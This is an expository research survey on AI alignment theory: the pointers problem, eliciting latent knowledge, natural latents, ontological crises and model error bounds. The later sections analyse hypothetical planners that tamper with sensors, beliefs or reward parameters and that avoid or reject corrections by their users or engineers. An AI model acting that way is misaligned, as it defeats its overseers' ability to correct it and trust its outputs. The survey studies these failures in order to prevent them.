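Statisticians have long argued about how seriously to take such variables. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 criticism of the users of factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations among test scores by a few underlying factors. Everitt complains that investigators name a factor and then treat it as a thing that exists in its own right. If verbal ability means whatever certain tests have in common, it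 is just shorthand for the correlations among those tests. If every latent variable were like that, it would make little sense to want its true value, as opposed to its apparent value, to be high.

Wentworth thinks that at least some of the variables in a model refer to patterns in the actual world. The variable "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different model could discover the same pattern, because the predictions it supports come true no matter who makes them.

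Because a person's model mixes real and doubtful variables, an AI has two ways to plan, each with a problem. It can use the person's model, which contains every variable the person values but may predict badly, causing plans to fail. Or it can use its own, more accurate model, but some of those variables may not exist in it, which would leave the utility function without an input. Engineering the AI's model carefully does not solve this, because engineers do not control the person's model.

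Wentworth took the problem's name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, who illustrates the dilemma with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes several symptoms, but many psychologists see only a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Assuming a hidden condition makes the model simpler whether or not the condition exists, because linking five symptoms to each other takes up to ten connections, while linking each of them to one hidden variable takes five. Suppose that people can think only in terms of the hidden variable, while an AI represents the symptoms and their connections in detail. The AI could in principle treat patients better than anyone, but its model contains no variable called "depression" to reduce. It would be a mistake for the AI to go back to the cruder model, and a worse one to try to convince people that depression has gone.

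### How much a missing referent matters

Several readers thought that wanting ghosts to be happy was harmless. If a person wants nonexistent beings to be happy, an AI with the same wish wastes some effort but does no more damage than the person would. The person may also only want ghosts to be happy if they exist. Someone can want this without believing in ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, an AI with this wish has nothing to do.

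Demski answered with a stronger case, a society whose members justify honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they would eventually settle on something else to believe and do. But they might not trust that reaction in advance, and would want help thinking it through. An AI that predicted their reaction perfectly and acted on it would be serving a judgment they did not endorse. Another reader replied that such minds are possible but contrived, because people would still want most of the same things, such as protecting their families, after learning that there are no ghosts.

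That reply is persuasive about ghosts but less so about depression, happiness or friendship. These might turn out to be convenient summaries rather than basic features of the world, and a much better model might leave them out. One commenter argued that this need not matter either, since people can want more tables without tables being fundamental. In the commenter's view, the AI should work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would accept on reflection, and then use them. Demski agreed that it should, but an AI doesn't do this merely by having a good model and a utility function, so somebody has to design it to.

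Two proposals show what such a design might involve. One reviewer, who considered Wentworth's question important but close to earlier work on what happens when a single agent changes its ontology, suggested treating the person as someone who is still learning. The person starts from a rough model that contains the valued variables but leaves most of the laws open. Each detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map f from its own states s′ to states of the rough model. If r is the reward function on the rough model, the reward of a detailed state is

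r(f(s′)).

A hypothesis about atoms, for example, would include a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as trees. The agent can then pursue trees without knowing in advance which hypothesis is true. The reviewer left open what the agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but map them to different states of the rough model.

Demski proposes that the AI adopt the person's prior beliefs as well as their utility function. If an AI's model implies that the moon is made of blue cheese, the person has good reason to distrust plans based on that model, even if the AI has the right utility function. An AI that started from the person's prior would accept a surprising new model only if the evidence for it would persuade the person too. Human beliefs contain many errors, so Demski means the prior that people would endorse on reflection.

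This allows the AI to know more than the person. Someone with an ordinary understanding of depression can recognize that an excellent psychiatrist judges it better and trust the psychiatrist's estimate over their own. Similarly, Demski would have the AI use models whose estimates, according to the person's beliefs, track the true value of what the person cares about. Agreement with the person's own estimates would be the wrong test, because an AI could pass it by deceiving the person. The proposal avoids using the person's model for detailed predictions, but it still relies on the person to judge which sources are reliable, and a town council that trusts its flood gauge too much would judge badly.

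### Why perfect prediction does not settle the binding

Even without these difficulties, the objective can be about the wrong variable. This can happen even when everything the person values exists and the AI's model represents all of it and predicts perfectly.

In the flood example, a fully accurate model contains one variable for "town is dry" and another for "gauge reads dry". The model's accuracy doesn't determine which one the objective should use.

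Designers might hope to settle this by training. Say they have records of 1,000 past floods, each labeled as a success or a failure, and that the gauge disagreed with the streets in 50 of them. They look for the variable that fits the labels best:

| Where the labels come from | Labels that fit "town is dry" | Labels that fit "gauge reads dry" |
|---|---|---|
| People inspected the streets, but the records include only the 950 floods in which the gauge was right | 950 of 950 | 950 of 950 |
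| People inspected the streets in all 1,000 floods | 1,000 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| People read the gauge in all 1,000 floods | 950 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

When the records leave out the faulty readings, both bindings fit perfectly. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses change only if one makes the data more probable than the other does, so the choice between the bindings still depends on whatever favored one before training. Labels from street inspections of all the floods show which binding is wrong, while labels copied from the gauge lead training to select the wrong one. The world model is the same in every row of the table, and improving its predictions would not change any of the numbers. The designers need better labels or some other way to identify the variable they mean.

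Watching what people do faces a similar limit. Wentworth showed in a reply to a reader that the choices of an ideal agent cannot reveal whether it values latent variables or observations. Let o stand for everything the agent will observe and a for its action. Define a new utility function

u′(o, a) = E[ u(X) | o, do(a) ],

which gives each combination of observations and action the average utility of the hidden states that might lie behind it. Averaging u′ over the possible observations gives the same number as averaging u over the possible worlds:

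E[ u(X) | do(a) ] = Σ_o P(o | do(a)) · u′(o, a).

An agent that maximizes u′ will therefore make the same choices as one that maximizes u. The equivalence holds for one fixed model, because u′ has that model's inferences built in. Hibbard's u(h) is a function of this kind.

Real people are even harder to interpret because they also make mistakes. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that many combinations of a utility function and a pattern of irrationality fit the same human behavior. Preferring the simplest combination does not help, and may even select a utility function with its sign reversed, together with the assumption that the person consistently acts against it.

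One commenter argued that people can identify the right variables just by naming them, because an advanced AI will understand English very well. Another, writing after the release of GPT-4, pointed out that language models already work out which butter someone means by "pass the butter". This is good evidence that AI models contain counterparts of many ordinary human concepts, and that the ghosts example is not typical. But Wentworth replied that an AI's model can contain the right variable without that variable being the AI's objective. Suppose designers train an AI to maximize how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in exchange for the design of a fusion power plant. The AI may understand the request completely and still deliver a design with harmful side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

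The commenter suggested calling this a problem of motivation, separate from the problem of finding the referent. The distinction is useful because an alien could learn exactly what people mean by happiness and still not care about it. Wentworth prefers a broader definition, in which solving the pointers problem means specifying what people want well enough that a system following the specification would do it. On either definition, a system can understand a word without computing its objective on what the word refers to.

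### Reporting what is so and what a person would believe

The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the source of the SmartVault example, is about the same gap in a system that answers questions. Christiano and colleagues add a component called the reporter to the vault's predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Designers train it on cases where people are confident of the answer.

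Two different kinds of reporter can do well in this training. A "direct translator" finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and reports that. Their answers are identical when the camera works and people understand what they see. If a thief replaces the diamond and leaves the video unchanged, the translator says the diamond is gone, while the simulator says it is still there. In the flood example, a direct translator that has information about the wedged gauge would give the town a 50% chance of staying dry, while a simulator of a council that trusts the gauge would say the town will stay dry.

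Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If a clever fake fooled the people who wrote the labels, the translator's correct answer counts as an error and the simulator's wrong answer counts as correct. This is the bottom row of the table, with human belief in place of the gauge. More careful labeling helps where people can check the answers, but the reporter is meant to answer questions they can't check. Christiano and colleagues also considered favoring simple reporters, but found that this could backfire because the simulator needs only a model of human reasoning, while the translator has to connect that reasoning to a predictor that may be far more complicated.

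Demski sees the same pattern in almost any form of feedback. A learner can model either what the feedback is meant to teach or the process that produces the feedback, and a designer who evaluates only the learner's outputs cannot tell which it has modeled. Asking an AI for its reasons does not avoid the problem if its explanations come from the same kind of training.

The diamond is an easy case in one respect. Everyone agrees that it exists and on what it would mean for it to be gone, so the translator has something definite to translate. With ghosts or depression, there might be no correct translation.

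### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth expected that a general method of translating between models exists, and that it could report an error when a variable has no counterpart instead of returning a wrong one. Demski doubted that one could impose such a method from outside, because how to carry a value over to a new model depends partly on what the person would want. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) is the main attempt at the mathematics of translation, and gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable must be a function of another's.

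It is not obvious that such conditions exist. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that theories can agree on every testable prediction and still differ completely in their internal structure. In practice, though, concepts often coincide. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing it. Neural networks also contain many structures that people can interpret.

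A result by Ziyin and Chuang suggests that accuracy alone does not explain this agreement. They studied deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network, and proved that two of them trained by the standard method learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if their sizes and training data differ. Most solutions that fit the data equally well do not have this property. The agreement comes from the training method, and the proof suggests at least six ways it can fail. Agreement between AI models and people is also incomplete. In 2026, researchers compared how models and people sort objects into categories and found that some models classified some vegetables as fruit and some harmless objects as weapons.

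Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything that might happen in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the relation between the two parts with a latent variable Λ, and Bob uses some other variable. A latent variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Whatever X₁ reveals about X₂, it reveals by way of Λ.
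- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is the standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, measuring any moderately large portion gives nearly the same temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of molecules in one portion provides almost no further information about the motion of molecules in a distant one.

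The theorem assumes that Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition. If Alice's variable is natural, it is then a function of any such variable Bob uses, because both parts of the world carry the information in Alice's variable, and everything they share has to pass through Bob's. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each part alone determines her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

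In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits of entropy, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. She starts out considering every bias of the coin equally likely. Once she knows the second batch, her average uncertainty about the majority result of the first is 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result. This bound is somewhat loose, since a direct calculation gives roughly 0.04 bits.

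The flood example shows where the guarantee can fail. The two parts of the world are the gauge and an accurate street camera, and the latent variable is "town is dry". Suppose that under plan A, which opens the relief gate, the gauge errs only in the 5% of cases where it reads "wet" in a dry town. The reading then leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the town, so redundancy holds fairly well. Under plan B, which tampers with the gauge, the gauge always reads "dry" and the town floods half the time. The uncertainty rises to 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no variable, so a variable that was nearly natural under ordinary conditions no longer is. Using two sensors that the plan leaves alone would restore the condition, but somebody has to think of choosing them.

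The theorem also establishes that a translation exists but doesn't specify it. Bob's variable may consist of millions of numbers, and Alice's may be a complicated function of them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world. The binding would have to come from this step, which the theorem doesn't cover.

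Redundancy also excludes some of what motivated the pointers problem. If an exact natural latent is a function of X₁, it cannot be something X₁ leaves undecided, such as whether a smile in a photograph is sincere. One can choose larger parts of the world that nobody observes in full, such as the molecules of the gas, but then Alice and Bob have to agree in their predictions about things neither of them can check.

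### Newer results and harder concepts

Researchers who want to look for natural latents in real data have a further difficulty, because the redundancy condition has two versions. The version above is called deterministic. The stochastic version requires only that, once one part of the world is known, the other adds nothing about Λ. For two long batches of tosses of the same coin, the coin's exact bias nearly meets the stochastic condition, since one batch already gives a good estimate. It fails the deterministic condition because no finite batch reveals the bias exactly. Whether the bias is above or below one half comes much closer to meeting both conditions.

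According to the online introduction to *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell moved to deterministic latents because they give a cleaner guarantee. Stochastic latents are easier to find. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, one can search a dataset for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. If any stochastic natural latent could be turned into a deterministic one of similar quality, finding a stochastic latent this way would show that a deterministic one also exists. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this in 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that one of its steps was false. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation* (Lorell, 2025) proves a corrected version of that step with a different measure of error.

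In August 2026 Lorell proved the full theorem for two parts of the world with finitely many states. The total error of the best deterministic latent is at most C times that of any stochastic one, where C is a fixed constant. Language models helped write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lorell's value for C was 1,771. Other contributors, also working with AI models, soon lowered it to 96 and extended the result to any number of parts, with a bound that depends on how many parts there are. They also showed that C cannot be below about 1.95.

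The size of the constant matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, which is very good, a constant of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits. That is hardly a guarantee for a yes-or-no variable like "town is dry". A constant of 2 would lower that limit to 0.02 bits. Numerical searches on small examples suggest that the true constant is near 2, but nobody has proved it.

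*Condensation* (2025) presents another theory, by Sam Eisenstat, of when it makes sense to introduce a latent variable. It starts from the question of how to encode information efficiently, and it too gives conditions under which different agents will arrive at the same variables.

A more basic uncertainty is whether such conditions hold for the things people value most. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using a few convenient examples, such as gases, coins, dogs and trees, and seldom working through the mathematics for something like friendship or goodness. It proposes a standard list of test cases for the theory, from balls in general and one particular ball, through oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs in general and one particular dog, to monogamy and consciousness. The list is a plan for future tests, with no results yet.

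Readers of the list suggested harder cases. One proposed chairs, which vary widely in shape and may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another proposed honesty. People who set poisoned ant traps deceive the ants, but hardly anyone would call them dishonest, perhaps because people don't see ants as partners in communication. If honesty applies only between agents of roughly similar standing, a much more capable AI might represent the human concept accurately and conclude that it doesn't apply to how the AI treats people.

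## What happens to the objective when the model is revised

A planner that learns has to carry its objective from one model to the next. The pointers problem arises between two agents with different variables, but a single planner can face much the same problem when it replaces its own model. Its utility function takes the old variables as input, and the new model may not contain them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. A model's *ontology* is the set of objects and variables it uses to describe the world. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may have no variable for them.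 The agent cannot rank plans until it has translated its goal into the new model's variables.

There are two ways to avoid the crisis, and both have drawbacks. One is to define the objective over observations, which needs no translation because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about changes in the environment and any signal is only a proxy for them. The other is for the planner to keep its first ontology forever and fit all later evidence into it. The utility function would always have the input it needs, but a planner that started with classical atoms would have to explain quantum effects by increasingly strange arrangements of those atoms, or fail to predict them.

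### Translating utility between two models

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the model moves to a new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each state. The new state determines the probability of each observation, and another matrix, A, lists these probabilities for every state.

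Let O₀ be the old model, with utility function U, and O₁ the new one. The method looks for a map φ that assigns each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to several with different probabilities. The new utility of a state s is then the average

U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U(s′),

summed over the old states s′. To choose φ, de Blanc requires that it depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly identical in structure, φ should come close to a one-to-one match.

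To measure this, he adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones, and asks how well each model can simulate the other. For example, one can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with φ, applying the action there, and translating the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The method picks the φ and ψ that minimize the total mismatch

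Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over all states. If the model being imitated assigns probability 1 to an outcome and the imitation assigns it probability q, the divergence is −log₂ q bits, which is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 bit for q = 0.5.

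### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Its old model has four places in a row, and it now discovers that there are five. A simple search program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best map from ten runs gives the first three columns of this table:

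| New place | Old place under φ | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if the old places were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, because the observations determine which places φ matches to the ends. If φ assigned new place 4 to the old right end half of the time, the old model would predict seeing the right end from there with probability 0.5, while the new model rules it out. This would add 1 bit to the mismatch.

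The fit is worse in the middle of the corridor, because four places cannot fully reproduce the behavior of five. In the new model, moving right from place 2 leads to place 3. On the route through the old model, new place 2 maps to old place 2, moving right leads to old place 3, and ψ maps that to new place 4 with probability 0.715 and to new place 3 with probability 0.283. The mismatch is −log₂ 0.283, or about 1.8 bits.

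The last column applies the same map to a different goal, under which every step to the right was worth 1 in the old corridor. In the new corridor, the four steps are worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. An agent with this goal would now care twice as much about the steps next to the ends as about the middle two, although there is no reason in the goal for this difference.

### Where the method is arbitrary

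De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is computationally infeasible for large models. The search found several local optima, maps that no small change would improve, so separate runs can give the agent different utility functions. The criterion also weights all states equally, however often the agent visits them, and weights errors about transitions the same as errors about observations. Other weights would be just as defensible and could produce a different map.

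A deeper problem is that U doesn't appear in the criterion, so the map preserves what the old model needed for prediction, which may not be what the designers cared about. Two new states with the same image under φ get the same utility, so the translated goal cannot depend on any distinction that the old model lacked.

Suppose the flood-planning service starts with the faulty model, which treats a "dry" gauge reading as a dry town, and later learns an accurate one. In the old model, the town is dry whenever somebody has wedged the gauge. The new model distinguishes a dry town with a wedged gauge from a flooded town with a wedged gauge, but the gauge reads "dry" in both. The two models' predicted readings match exactly only if φ maps both to states that are dry in the old model, so the flooded town also gets a utility of 1. The service therefore still recommends wedging the gauge, even though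 it now predicts the flood correctly.

A new scientific theory often explains how some of the old theory's concepts translate into its own. The kinetic theory of gases explains which motions of molecules make up temperature. Such a link is better evidence for a translation than a structural match, but it doesn't settle how to value things the old theory did not describe. De Blanc suggests that programmers could define a family of possible models and translate the utility function to all of them before turning the agent on, so that it would always have a utility function. The translation would be just as arbitrary, but people could inspect it first.

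### Matching the specification again

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* takes another route. Instead of translating the old utility function, Hibbard's agent keeps the designers' specification and matches it to each new model afresh. Let λ(h_m) again be the model learned from the history up to time m, and let *proc* be the matching procedure, which returns a utility function. Hibbard combines them into a two-argument utility function,

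u_proc(h_m, h) = proc(λ(h_m))(h).

The first argument determines which model supplies the variables, and the second is the possible history to be scored. If the specification for the flood service includes photographs of dry and flooded streets, the matching procedure can bind the specification to the water in the streets once the model has a variable for it. De Blanc's map could not make this repair because it uses only the two models. The drawback is that the result depends entirely on the matching procedure.

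The notation also makes us choose which history to use as the first argument, a choice hidden in a one-argument utility function. When the planner scores a history that extends ten years into the future, the first argument could be the history the planner has today or the one it will have in ten years.

### Scoring by the present model or the future one

Under a third plan, plan C, the flood service alters its own model so that the variable "town dry" has probability 1 from then on, and does nothing to the river. The service's current model is accurate.

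| Plan | Score by the present model | Score by the model the service will have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A: open the gate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C: alter the model | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A service that scores the future by its future model chooses plan C. A service that scores by its present model gains nothing from C, because the present model predicts that the town will flood half the time and that the altered model will be wrong about the flooding.

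The service has to calculate both columns with its present model, since an agent can optimize only against its current belief, as *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) observes of agents that learn while they optimize. In one column the service predicts the water, and in the other it predicts the output of its own future software. An objective based on the future model's output has the same weakness as one based on the gauge.

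An earlier version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* discusses such plans as belief tampering. It compares them to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would let people believe that the world is perfect. The paper argues that an agent has no incentive to tamper if it scores the future states it predicts, because it chooses actions using its present beliefs, even when those actions would change what it believes later. A designer could create the incentive by having the agent predict and score its own future "mental states" instead.

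An agent that scores plans with its present model can still take future evidence into account, because that model includes rules for interpreting observations the agent has yet to make.

### Whose reward function counts

The same choice arises for the utility function, which a planner might also be able to change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters set the reward for each rock and each diamond at +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a parameter by stepping on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both parameters. The result depends on how the agent scores the future:

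| What the agent uses to score the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward function in force at that future time | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its present reward function, allowing for the effect of changes on its later choices | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and collects rocks |
| Its present reward function, as if its later choices would follow that function too | Does not avoid the user, gets corrected, and collects diamonds |
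| The reward function the user intends, with the user's correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second and third rows both score by the present reward function, an idea the paper credits to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Scoring this way removes the motive to flip the parameters for easy reward. But an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later choices has a reason to prevent it, because a future self that collects diamonds won't collect the rocks the agent values now. The agent in the third row plans as if it would stay the same, so it has no such reason to prevent the correction, but it also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents.

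These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which may not be true. If other agents can read the reward function, for instance, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent in the second row, the results also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. If it does, the agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

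Hibbard applies the same principle to people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes an AI that simulates each person, shows the simulated person a possible future, and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. The utility of that future is the average rating. If the ratings came from people as they will be in that future, the AI could raise its score by altering those people, for example by drugging the residents of a flooded town until they are content. Hibbard therefore adds a parameter for the time the raters come from and sets it to the present, so that people as they are now judge the future.

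### The cost of fixing the standard

A utility function computed from an approximate model only approximates what the designers meant, and keeping it fixed would preserve its errors. Hibbard therefore wants the agent to recompute it as its model improves. The agent's program would make these updates automatically, but an agent that maximizes its current utility function may calculate that it would do better by removing them from its program. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this conflict between following present values and learning future ones, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

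Hibbard's own solution lets the raters change over time but filters out actions that make people easier to please. After each action, the agent compares how people at later times rate a series of events with how people from just before the action would rate the same events. Suppose the ratings at three later times differ from the earlier standard by +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The strictest version of the filter rejects the action because one difference is positive. A milder version accepts it because the differences add up to −0.1. The agent records a rejected action with a value of 0 and learns from its records which actions to choose. Hibbard argues that the agent has less reason to stop the raters' standard from changing because the recorded values already reflect a changing standard, but he acknowledges that he cannot prove the design is stable.

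The filter doesn't distinguish manipulation from improvement. A new school might lead people to appreciate the same events more, and the strict version would then give the school a value of 0. This is awkward for the design because its author expects better education and less poverty to change human values considerably.

### Whether a planner favors correcting its own model

Hibbard argues that an agent with a model-based utility function will seek accurate observations because it needs them to choose well. An opposing argument is that a planner may count a correction to its model as a loss, because it has to evaluate the correction using the uncorrected model.

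Suppose training has left a planner with the false prediction that certain forbidden actions, such as deceiving people, always end in disaster. The planner considers a change to its software that would remove the error. Its present model predicts that the corrected planner would take forbidden actions and that this would lead to disaster, so the change gets a very low score and the planner rejects it. The model may even contain the information that the prediction is false, but this makes no difference unless the search uses it when computing the score.

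The two arguments concern different ways of changing a model, which the flood example can separate. Suppose the service gives probability p to the hypothesis that an old dam is weak and will burst if the relief gate opens, which would certainly flood the town. If the dam is sound, opening the gate keeps the town dry with probability 0.9. Leaving the river alone keeps it dry with probability 0.5 in either case. The service can keep its model as it is. It can let an engineer overwrite the model with the statement that the dam is sound, after which it will open the gate. Or it can order a free and perfectly reliable test of the dam and then decide. By its present model, opening the gate scores 0.9(1 − p), and the test scores 0.9(1 − p) + 0.5p:

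| Probability p that the dam is weak | Keep the model | Overwrite the model | Test the dam, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

If the dam is sound, the test and the overwriting would both leave the service with a true belief, but at p = 0.6 it wants the test and rejects the overwriting. Hibbard's claim holds for the test as long as the service is uncertain and the result could change its decision. If the test carried a fee, it would also have to be worth more than the fee. The opposing argument holds for the overwriting whenever the service currently considers the gate too risky to open. At p = 1, the service is certain of a falsehood and sees no value in the test either, so even the smallest fee would stop it from testing.

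If the planner expects engineers to overwrite only false beliefs, it can treat an engineer's decision to overwrite one as evidence about the dam, like a test result. The agent in the last row of the grid-world table treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward in much the same way. The planner needs a sound assumption about how reliable the engineers are. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent with a wrong assumption of this kind may dismiss a correct update as uninformative.

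The objective must also keep its meaning when the model is corrected. The same paper describes a reward function that reads an agent's internal belief state, a list of numbers. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is the first number, it drops from 0.9 to 0.1 although neither the world nor the agent's confidence has changed, and the retrained agent will pursue the opposite of the original goal. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its old model, however inaccurate, unless the designers update the reward function to match the new model. An agent that plans as if its model would never change has no such reason, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

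Many systems don't make this decision, because their designers build the correction into the software. *OPINE-World* (2026), for example, describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The agent knows which actions it can take but not what they do, and it treats the relevant objects, the rules and the reward as unknown. Its planner either pursues reward according to the current model or explores what the model leaves uncertain. Such a planner can improve its model even if its reward objective includes no preference for accuracy. That preference starts to matter when the planner can predict how its actions will affect its own retraining, because it can then choose plans that prevent a correction or bring one about.

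## Whether a more accurate model turns an internal objective into one about reality

A planner that keeps correcting its model gets better at predicting the results of its plans. It still computes every score inside the model, but this may stop making a practical difference. As the model's error falls, the plan that scores best in the model comes closer to scoring best in the actual world. With a perfect model of the river and the town, the flood service would recommend a plan as good as the one it would pick if it could try every plan first.

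A rough model is enough when the choice depends on a single prediction. For example, opening the relief gate keeps the town dry with probability 0.9, and leaving the river alone does so with probability 0.5. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most e, the gate scores at least 0.9 − e and the alternative at most 0.5 + e, so the service opens the gate whenever e is below 0.2. A plan that runs for years depends on a long chain of predictions, and their errors accumulate.

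### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much a model's errors can accumulate. It compares the real world with a model that has the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. A plan is a rule that fixes an action for every state. At each step the planner receives a score u(s) between 0 and 1 for the current state s, and a score t steps ahead is multiplied by gᵗ, where g is a discount factor below 1. With g = 0.9, the total is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, or 1/(1 − g) in general.

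The error e is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the actual and modeled probabilities of any set of next states. If the town stays dry with probability 0.90 and the model predicts 0.89, the distance is 0.01. The lemma requires e to be at most this large in every state and for every action.

Let T(s′ | s) be the real probability that the plan leads from s to s′, and V(s) the plan's real value from s onward. Then

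V(s) = u(s) + g Σ T(s′ | s) · V(s′),

and the same equation with T̂ and V̂ gives the value that the model predicts. Subtracting one from the other leaves two sums:

V̂(s) − V(s) = g Σ [T̂(s′ | s) − T(s′ | s)] · V̂(s′) + g Σ T(s′ | s) · [V̂(s′) − V(s′)].

The first sum is the error from a single wrong step. The model moves at most e of the probability from some states to others, and the values of two states differ by at most 1/(1 − g), so this sum is at most e/(1 − g). The second is an average of the errors from the next state onward. If D is the largest error from any state, then D ≤ g·e/(1 − g) + g·D, and therefore

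D ≤ g·e/(1 − g)².

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) writes the bound with an extra 2 in the denominator because it measures the error by a sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation.

The result also extends from predicting the value of one plan to choosing among many. The model may underrate the plan that is actually best by up to D and overrate the selected plan by up to D. Since the selected plan scored at least as well in the model, its actual value is at most 2D below that of the best plan.

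The lemma is slightly too pessimistic. Its proof allows the model to misplace a further e of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which the world and the model still agree, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − e per step. This gives the exact limit

D ≤ 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)).

They show that it is exact with a two-state example, which also works for a town. Suppose the town is certain to stay dry forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance at each step of a flood that never recedes. For g = 0.9, the real value is 10 and the predicted value is 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.17. Doubling both limits gives the shortfall of the chosen plan:

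| Discount g | Highest possible total | Error e | Shortfall by the lemma, at most | Shortfall by the exact limit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.178 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 18 (no guarantee) | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 19.8 | 18.0 |

The claim is therefore correct in the limit, but the model has to be very accurate before the guarantee is useful. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the loss grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − g). In the table, the same error of 0.001 reduces the total by up to 1.8% over a horizon of 10 steps and almost 20% over 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees will have to come from how people train models, because better mathematics can't improve the bound much.

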